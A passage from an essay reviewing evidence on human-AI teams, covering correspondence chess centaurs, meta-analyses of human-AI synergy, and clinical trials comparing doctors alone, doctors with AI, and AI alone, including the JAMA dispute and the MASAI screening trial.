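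He is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he says that engines based on neural networks, which had taken over in the previous two years, changed everything. He ran such engines on his old games and found serious errors in almost all of them. He thought the main hope left for humans might be long manoeuvres in fixed positions. His example is a game from the 32nd final in which he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn by a single square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

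The second account fits the results better. Edwards's examples of human ideas defeating engines come from games that began in 2017 or earlier, and neither of his wins in the final depended on a human idea.

Still, draws don't prove that people add nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as strong players have believed since the nineteenth century, then two nearly perfect players will draw whether or not one of them has a useful human partner. The human may find slightly better moves, but those moves no longer affect the result. An AI that optimizes only for results then has as much reason to stop consulting the human as it would if the human knew nothing.

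A direct test would be to enter an engine in a top correspondence event with no human choosing its moves. Edwards says people who think they could draw these games by running Stockfish on a laptop should prove it. Starting games from unbalanced positions would also help, because fewer would end in draws. One player in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) mentions a new ICCF tournament of this kind. If teams using similar engines and hardware got consistently different results there, that would be some evidence that the people still matter.

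### Why a team might do worse than its own engine

A centaur should do at least as well as its engine if the human always plays the engine's first choice, so some people doubt that a centaur could ever be worse. But a human who always follows the engine adds nothing. Like the doctor who overrides an AI's diagnoses, a human who rejects the engine's moves helps only if they can tell which ones are wrong, and a better engine makes fewer wrong moves.

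Even a player who means to follow the engine can do worse than it. Reading its output and entering moves takes time, which matters in a fast game, and the player can copy a move wrongly. During the 33rd final, one contributor to Uski's thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) predicted that the only win might come from a player miscopying the engine's move. A team therefore has to gain something from human judgement just to match the engine alone.

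Tournament results don't isolate that gain, because a centaur rarely plays against its own engine on the same hardware. A winning team may just have had faster computers. Edwards had two servers that could together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he blamed the Russian team's poor result in one correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting such machines. But three Russians were among the ten players who shared the 33rd world title, so hardware may matter less than Edwards thought, at least for players who only need to avoid losing. Faster hardware could equally explain an engine's victory over centaurs, and the 2017 result is open to the same doubt.

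There are also too few games to measure a centaur's advantage over its own engine. Suppose a centaur would score 55 per cent against that engine in the long run, with half the games ending in draws. It would take about 200 games to distinguish that advantage clearly from chance (by two standard errors). If 98 per cent of games end in draws, even a team that wins all the others scores only 51 per cent. A 50-game match would then have one decisive game on average, and a mistake in copying a move could decide the match.

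I therefore put little weight on any single tournament. Stronger evidence of the decline comes from the agreement among several kinds of records over twenty years, including testimony from players who would have liked to remain useful.

### How far chess generalises

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who criticises Cowen and Kasparov for presenting centaurs as a model for the future of work. Gwern thought it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human became a liability. He put the centaur era at "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in the board game Go. The top Go professional Lee Sedol won a game in 2016 because the program AlphaGo badly misjudged a position, so a strong human might have helped it then. Gwern thought that a new version had made human partners a liability by the following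 year. That judgement may be premature, since players later learned to exploit weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

In the heading of a post, avturchin goes further, claiming that no human-machine combination stays useful for more than ten years. That figure is not in Gwern's comment, and the chess record doesn't support it as a general rule. In games of about 90 minutes, the combination may have been useful from 1998 to around 2013, though the evidence is mixed throughout that period. In correspondence chess, Edwards was still finding winning ideas in 2017 that engines missed, twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. How long the combination stays useful depends on how much time people have to look for mistakes as well as on how quickly the machine improves.

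A commenter on the post objected that chess, with its limited options and full information, is weak evidence about human work in general. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when they liked the result. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally to using chess as evidence that centaurs won't last in other work.

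I think the objection is right about some kinds of human contribution and wrong about others. Both players and both engines see the whole board, so a person in a centaur team almost never knows anything about the position that the engine doesn't. The person can still offer a different way of choosing moves, with different mistakes. Chess therefore tests only the second half of the premise that humans have information the AI lacks or make different mistakes. It suggests that where machines can practise easily and every attempt gets a clear score, the value of different mistakes can fall close to zero, as the weighting formula implies.

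The doctor who saw a patient walk in, or the surgeon who knows that a trainee will do the stitching, knows something that a stronger AI couldn't work out from the same data. Chess players rarely have such knowledge. The closest equivalent is knowing the opponent. Edwards, for example, chose an opening because his opponent had once handled it inaccurately, but a database could supply that fact. The decline of centaurs is therefore little evidence of how long people will be useful as sources of facts that AI systems lack, since that depends on what the systems can observe.

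The aim of a chess game is also fixed, so nobody has to judge which outcome is desirable. A hospital, however, has to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, and a company may not know what it wants from a project until it sees a first version. Better search for moves doesn't answer such questions, and chess gives no evidence about whether human answers to them will stay useful.

Correspondence chess players still have authority over every move, although it is now hard to find a result that their choices improved. They remain in charge because the rules require it and because they enjoy playing. Entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by almost 23 per cent in a year, according to Tani's 2026 report.

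## Experiments comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone

Chess tournaments rarely match a team of a person and an engine against the same engine playing alone, but researchers have made this kind of comparison on other tasks in more than a hundred controlled experiments. In a typical experiment, some participants answer questions unaided, others see an AI's suggestion before answering, and the researchers score the AI's suggestions as a third set of answers.

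Augmentation means that a human with AI does better than the human alone, and synergy means that they do better together than either does alone. In the earlier example, the doctor gets 80 patients in 100 right, the AI 90, and the team 85 when the doctor has the final say. The team's augmentation is therefore 5 patients (85 − 80) and its synergy is −5 (85 − 90). A hospital that had only the doctor would do better by adding the AI, but better still by using the AI alone.

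An AI's reason to consult people depends on synergy, since augmentation measures how much the AI helps them. Positive synergy shows that a person improved on the AI's work in a way relevant to this question only if the AI alone did better than the person alone. If the person alone did better, positive synergy shows that even a weaker AI can help a person.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentage correct or an expert's grade, so researchers often pool results using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate differences. If scores in the hospital example typically vary by 10 points, the team has an augmentation of 0.5 and a synergy of −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An augmentation of 0.5 means that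 the average team outscores about 69 per cent of people working alone, if the scores follow a bell curve. We can't calculate how many more patients get the right diagnosis from this figure alone, because that also depends on how much the scores vary.

### AI helps people more than people help AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments supplied more than one effect size because they tested several kinds of help or measured several outcomes. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better (synergy, −0.23).

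The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when researchers publish successful results more often than unsuccessful ones. The synergy figure may be slightly too low, because its baseline is whichever of the human and the AI scored higher, and the higher of two noisy scores is often partly due to luck.

The averages also combine very different results, with synergy of 0.46 when the human was the better performer and −0.54 when the AI was. In more than 95 per cent of the setups, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust their own answer.

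They illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, and they overrode good advice from the AI. They were better at identifying birds, and there they used the AI to correct some of their own mistakes.

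Average synergy was 0.19 for tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing, and −0.27 for choices from a fixed list. This difference gave some reason to expect that people would form better teams with generative AI, which produces text, images and code. But only 34 effect sizes came from open-ended tasks, and their average was not clearly different from zero.

On average, people working with generative AI have so far done worse than the better of the two alone. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect of 0.53 (augmentation), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with an average effect of −0.35 (synergy). The synergy figure rests on much less evidence, 171 effect sizes from 54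 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, average synergy was −0.20.

AI agents did most of the work for this update, from searching the literature to extracting the numbers, and will keep adding new studies. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on another company's model repeat some of the work. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the original decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The last result is reassuring about the extraction, though Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models from different families may make similar errors.

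A more serious limit is that the experiments differ so much. About 94 per cent of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor predictor of any particular team's synergy, and some teams did achieve synergy.

### Dividing the work

Teams may do better when people and AI do different parts of a task. In the 2026 update, teams with some division of labour had higher augmentation and synergy than teams without it. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance. Their synergy averaged 0.22, but with so few experiments the true figure could easily have been negative.

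Dividing the work plausibly helps, but the evidence for this is weak. If the AI and the person both produce a complete answer, someone has to decide between them, and people often decide badly. If a consultant interviews the client and the AI analyses the accounts, there are fewer such decisions to get wrong. However, Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some apparent effects may be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in ways that matter more, such as using tasks that are easy to split.

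Even if dividing the labour helps, the person is doing part of the job, which is different from advising the AI, judging its output or holding a veto. An AI that cares only about results has reason to keep this arrangement as long as the person does that part better or with fewer resources. For example, a consultant who is good at interviewing clients gets no say over the analysis, and loses the interviewing too if the AI becomes better at it.

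### Would people do better with practice?

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the 2024 result too pessimistic. Their reanalysis, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

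They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review and recorded what each experimental condition offered participants, with two people coding every condition independently. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, about 30 cases and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the right answer after each case. The reanalysis then estimated synergy with and without such feedback, and with and without explanations of the AI's advice:

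| What participants received | Synergy (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The bottom two rows cover only the studies with explanations. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and someone who never learns the right answer has no way to find out that the AI was wrong.

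The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that teams must lose, but much less reason to think that trained people would add something to a better AI. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, and the most promising row rests on 24 effect sizes. No study randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so teams in the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues added the features considered in the 2024 review to their analysis, but features nobody recorded could still explain the difference.

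In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about its reliability. But someone who learns to follow a better AI every time only raises synergy from negative to zero, because the pair then performs the same as the AI alone.

Feedback is also hard to get in many real jobs. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, warns that a chatbot's answer can't serve as independent feedback because it may be wrong. He adds that people who let AI think for them may lose skills. Where reliable outcomes arrive quickly, developers can use them to train the AI too, so the person may be learning to correct mistakes that the next version won't make.

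### A pattern across studies or a trend as AI improves?

The 2024 split compares different studies, with different people and tasks, so it doesn't show that synergy will go from positive to negative once the AI overtakes the person. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both the hotel and bird experiments, so its ability can't explain why one team lost and the other gained. The difference came from the task and how good people were at it.

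Comparing the two reviews doesn't settle the matter either. Average synergy was 0.12 lower in the update, a difference of only about one standard error. Synergy also didn't decline steadily over the years covered by the earlier review. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the earlier review's studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that most of that review's experiments predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers. Researchers may also choose harder tasks as AI improves, which would hide a trend even if every individual task had one.

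A better test keeps the task fixed and randomly gives people AIs of different ability. Two studies come close.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw the response of a randomly assigned model and answered again. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, workers with AI help were right 79.5 per cent of the time and the AI alone 78.7 per cent, too close to tell apart. With the stronger GPT-4o, workers with AI help were right 85.1 per cent of the time and the AI alone 88.4 per cent. The better AI made workers more accurate, but they were less accurate than the AI alone. Workers treated the two models much the same, giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the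 weight it deserved, and this reduced their accuracy more when the AI was better.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, compared far more models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none, and experts graded the work out of 7. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people alone averaged 3.5. Grades for the models alone rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them, from around 3.5 for the weakest to between 5 and 6 for the strongest. People using the models averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so they improved the weak models' work but made the strong models' work worse.

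People in Merali's experiment earned double pay for a grade of 5 or more, so many of those with the best models would have earned more by submitting the AI's work unchanged. Perhaps they couldn't tell how good it was, or gave the model worse instructions than the researcher did. They may also have used better models mainly to save time, since each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. None of these explanations gives the AI a reason to involve people for the sake of quality.

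These two experiments are better evidence of a trend than either review, because random assignment rules out the possibility that stronger models went to worse workers or harder questions. They cover short tasks and models that are now old, and the participants got little practice. But both indicate that when people keep the final say and don't change how they use it, a team falls behind its AI as the AI improves.

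That is not yet evidence that people's information becomes worthless. Recchia and colleagues address that question more directly by reanalyzing an earlier study in which people chatting with a language model beat both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success of people working with the model may therefore have come from giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy beats the model alone only if people know things the model doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues argue that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

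To measure the value of people's information separately from the quality of their decisions, an experiment would need another group of teams in which a person gives an answer but a statistical rule makes the decision. The rule would learn from past cases how much weight to give each person's answer. Researchers would repeat the experiment with increasingly strong AIs on the same cases and give some participants feedback. If teams led by people fell behind AI alone while the rule still gained from people's answers, people would be worth consulting but should not make the final decision. If the rule's gain also disappeared, people's answers would no longer add useful information on that task.

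Evidence is mixed on rules for combining or choosing between human and AI answers. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a method by Felipe Yáñez and colleagues that weights human and machine judgements by confidence. The combination can beat either alone, even on tasks where the AI is better than people. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's. With GPT-4o, the rule was right 87.7 per cent of the time, better than the workers' own final choices but slightly below the AI alone. With Llama, it did worse than the workers, probably because it used only the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question, while the workers could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

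## Doctors working with AI

Doctors should have a better chance of improving on an AI than the online workers in many of those experiments, because they train for years and can examine a patient whom the AI knows only from a written description. But in the main trials that compared doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone, doctors with AI never did clearly better than AI alone.

### Trials that also tested the AI alone

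Much of the recent work responds to a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes (written summaries of a patient's case). A randomly chosen group could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders marked the possible diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

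One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to get good answers from a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a remedy on 70 US doctors, using the same vignettes and marking scheme. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own averaged 85 per cent. Doctors who answered first averaged 75 per cent, rising to 82 per cent when they revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 per cent, with a median of 90 per cent.

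The trial found no clear difference between the AI's score and the teams' scores, but the AI's score rests on only 30 answers. Unaided doctors scored almost the same in both trials, so doctors in the later trial probably gained more because of the new workflow. The workflow brought them closer to the AI's level but not past it, so it produced augmentation but no clear synergy.

Doctors using AI fell further behind the AI alone in a trial of a stronger model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The doctors could give three diagnoses for each of up to ten difficult kidney cases. Those without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2 per cent of the time. Those with AI answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could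 revise their answers. Their final answers included the right diagnosis 57.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 alone did so 77.1 per cent of the time.

The doctors without AI had no other references to consult, which may have made the AI look more helpful than it would be in a hospital. Before the doctors in the other group saw GPT-5's suggestions, they were right only 25.4 per cent of the time, well below the rate for doctors who worked without AI. Chance may explain this, but doctors who expect help may also put less effort into their own answers. If so, the team had already lost some of the doctors' knowledge before the AI gave any advice.

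*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight recent comparisons of doctors with language models, but only three tested doctors and AI together. One is the 2024 trial. In another, by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. In the third, by McDuff and colleagues, 20 doctors worked on 302 hard cases from a medical journal. The table adds the two trials described above and gives all scores as percentages.

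| Trial | AI | What counted | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4 | Management decisions | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025) | PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | Right diagnosis in a list of ten | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | Diagnostic reasoning | 75 | 82 or 85 | 87 |
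| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Right diagnosis in a list of three | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

These trials differ too much in their cases and marking to show a trend as models improve. In all of them, though, doctors with AI scored higher on average than doctors alone and lower than the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed other data from six clinical settings and found the same order in each.

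Khosravi and Huo also point out that a hospital can't see this happening, because once it adopts a team, it records only the team's results. They propose re-running some cases with the AI alone and some with a doctor alone, choosing the cases at random with known probabilities. A case that had a one-in-five chance of a re-run then gets five times the weight in correcting the estimate. A hospital that repeated this with every new model could find out when its doctors stopped improving on the AI. Without such checks, it could keep doctors in the loop for years after they had started to lower accuracy, or remove them while they were still catching errors.

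### How teams lose accuracy

A team can do worse than its AI because the doctor rejects correct advice. Bentegeac and colleagues found 178 cases in which the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar figures for a different system, with individual doctors correcting 35 to 47 per cent of their initial errors after seeing its advice.

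These studies show what the doctors did but not why. Some people distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors described filtering the AI's output through their own reasoning. That hurt accuracy here, because when the doctors disagreed with GPT-5, the doctors were usually wrong.

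Doctors can also follow wrong advice. In the kidney trial, doctors changed only 1 of 69 correct answers to a wrong one after a bad suggestion. But GPT-5 was usually right, so they had few bad suggestions to follow. Researchers have to supply the errors themselves to measure this risk.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the AI, but for half the doctors, three of its suggestions contained planted errors. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI instead suggested ALS, citing a muscle test that did not appear in the case. Doctors who had the flawed advice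 averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who had accurate advice throughout.

That gap may overstate the harm, because the doctors with flawed advice also missed the help that good advice would have given them. The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap, if any, came from doctors abandoning correct ideas of their own. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on did little to help.

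Bad AI advice makes doctors less accurate, at least on written cases. We can't estimate from these experiments how much accuracy hospitals lose this way, because the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong. But the experiments do show a problem with using doctors to catch an AI's mistakes, since a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may come to share its error.

The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received the doctor's answer, and 3 per cent of the time when it went first. Doctors who answered first therefore got a second opinion that partly copied their own. A common recommendation is to have doctors commit to an answer before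 they see the AI's, but this doesn't solve the problem unless the software also hides their answer from the AI. It may not help the doctors much either. Bihorac mentions an experiment in which 48 doctors listened to heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

Loss of skill is harder to establish, because an hour-long trial can't detect it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a separate study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced to 22.4 per cent after they had used it routinely.

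Sánchez treats that fall as a reason to investigate, not a demonstrated effect. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so other changes between the periods could have contributed to the fall. It is still conjecture whether reliance on AI also erodes the ability to work out a diagnosis from a patient's history, and whether the skill would return with practice.

The design of the AI may also matter. Bihorac describes a study of medical students in China in which some used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, while others could ask an AI for answers. A week after losing access, 24.6 per cent of the students who had started with questions alone solved a difficult case. The figure was 14.4 per cent for those who could get answers from the start, and 9 per cent for those who had worked without AI. The analysis left out 107 of the 496 students,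 so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are evidence against the idea that any help from AI weakens a learner.

If routine reliance does erode skill, the doctor's informational worth will fall faster than improvements in AI alone would make it fall.

### The dispute in *JAMA*

These findings became a public argument in August 2026, when the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks:

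- getting relevant information from patients
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

They expect AI alone to overtake doctor-AI teams at these tasks, and think autonomous systems will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

Two of the essay's authors would profit if hospitals agreed with it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes Kent Anderson, who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing". The conflict of interest is a good reason to check which studies the authors chose. But the trials in the table above, which other researchers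 ran, point to the same conclusion as the essay.

The essay's case against human-AI teams draws on the pooled experiments discussed earlier, the history of chess, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctor-AI teams did no better than the AI alone. Its case that AI outperforms doctors is more uneven. In one cited study, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 trial with real patients is more impressive. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting a dose to a measured number is a narrow task with unusually quick and clear feedback. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated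 cases.

Even in real clinics, better performance on a task may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Ranji's objection applies to doctor-AI teams as much as to AI alone, since most trials of teams also use graded answers to written cases.

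Studies of doctors working with AI have the same limit as the experiments in other fields, because the doctor nearly always has the final say. They support removing the doctor's power to overrule the AI on tasks where the AI is clearly better, but they don't show that the doctor's observations are worthless to the AI.

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the essay's conclusion. In June 2026 it adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". He doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. A new AMA framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among doctors' lasting duties. The AMA represents doctors, so it also has an interest in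 the outcome. Its reply is mostly about who should be responsible for patients, which may justify giving doctors a veto but isn't evidence that the veto would improve diagnoses.

Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book about AI in medicine, engages more with the evidence. The *JAMA* essay criticised his prediction that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care while AI alone becomes medicine's "economy class". In his response, *On Straw Men and Doormen*, Wachter accepted that an AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors who intervene will sometimes get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts are important, so he thought doctors would still have to draw them out. He also worried more generally that people may only discover everything a worker did after automating the job, as a hotel might after replacing its doorman with an automatic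 door.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who say that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors in the United States misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That many errors leave a lot of room for improvement, but the figure doesn't establish whether a doctor who checks an AI's work removes more errors than they add.

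In the introduction to their answer, Wachter concedes part of the argument and now expects AI to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, a task that many doctors until recently thought would remain human. The remaining disagreement is about what else doctors bring to a visit and how much patients will continue to value it.

### Who gets the facts from the patient?

The hardest part of the dispute to settle is whether AI can collect the facts itself. Prasad, a physician who blogs about medical evidence, objects that in every study where a model beats doctors, a human expert had first assembled, checked and edited the case. This is a strong objection to most of the trials above. GPT-4's score of 92 per cent "alone" measures how well it reasoned from the observations of someone who had examined the patient and chosen what to write down.

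Wachter's main evidence is a 2026 Oxford study by Bean and colleagues. In it, language models diagnosed cases much less accurately from laypeople's descriptions than from the written vignettes. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms rather than their own, and could weaken "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache". A patient with that headache would be less likely to understate it and could answer follow-up questions about it.

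*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* contrasts Bean with AMIE, a system Google built to interview patients. Across 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians rated AMIE's questions about the patient's main complaint favourably 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for primary care doctors. AMIE was also ahead on past medical history (85 against 50 per cent) and current medication (68 against 45 per cent). The paper reports that AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the doctors.

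But AMIE's patients were actors, so they too were describing someone else's illness. Actors learn a scenario that contains the relevant facts, which probably makes them easier to interview than most sick people. They may therefore have made the task too easy, the opposite of the possible problem with Bean's participants. The doctors also had to interview by text chat, which few of them were used to, and they couldn't hear a patient's breathing or see how the patient walked in. Both sides had the same information, as in chess, so the study could only show which side used it better.

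A study by Ferber and colleagues in the same table gave an AI more of the work. In a simulated emergency department, the AI had to decide what to ask patients and which procedures to request. It diagnosed 87.8 per cent of cases correctly, against 78.1 per cent for doctors, and requested more of the relevant procedures. But another program produced the patients' answers from hospital discharge summaries, so the AI could discover only what a doctor had already found and recorded.

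Studies of real patients are scarcer. Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on one by Zeltzer and colleagues (2025), which covered 461 visits. An AI interviewed each patient by structured online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made their own. On average, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is the best evidence against the objection that AI outperforms doctors only when experts prepare the facts. But the patients had common acute complaints, and the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations.

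The results for individual visits are less one-sided than the average. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reports that the AI and the doctor differed in 199 visits, and that in 111 of these at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctor's recommendation was worse in 71 visits and the AI's in 40, so the doctor gave meaningfully better advice in about 9 per cent of all visits.

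Those 40 visits are some of the best evidence that doctors still have informational worth. How long that worth will last depends on why the doctors did better. If the AI had the right facts but reasoned badly, a better model may do as well without the doctor. If the doctors learned something in the visit that had not come out in the chat, better reasoning alone would not help, although a better interview or a camera might. To use the doctors' advice, an AI would also need a way to recognise these visits among the 111.

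Prasad adds that AMIE was 56 per cent accurate with 100 real patients. This is well below its score with actors, but it doesn't show that doctors would have done better with the same patients. A fair test would have an AI and a doctor separately interview the same real patients, with the doctor free to examine them. Researchers could then give the doctor's extra findings to the AI and see how often its diagnosis improved.

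### Dividing the cases

In all the trials in the table, the doctor and the AI judged the same cases. A hospital can also use an AI to decide which cases should get more human attention. The largest test of this is MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme with nearly 106,000 participants. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), as is standard practice. In the other, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

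Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported arm and 5.0 in the standard arm, while the number of readings fell by 44 per cent. The last analysis counted interval cancers, those that turn up before the next appointment, because finding more cancers at screening is less impressive if interval cancers also rise. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both arms.

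This is much stronger evidence for dividing work than the three small experiments in the 2024 review, and it fits the theory of information value. For most mammograms, a second radiologist's opinion has almost no chance of changing the decision, so the screening programme can reserve second readings for images where a disagreement is more likely to matter.

MASAI doesn't show that the remaining readings were necessary, because every mammogram still got at least one reading by a radiologist. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so we can't tell which led to the extra detections. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

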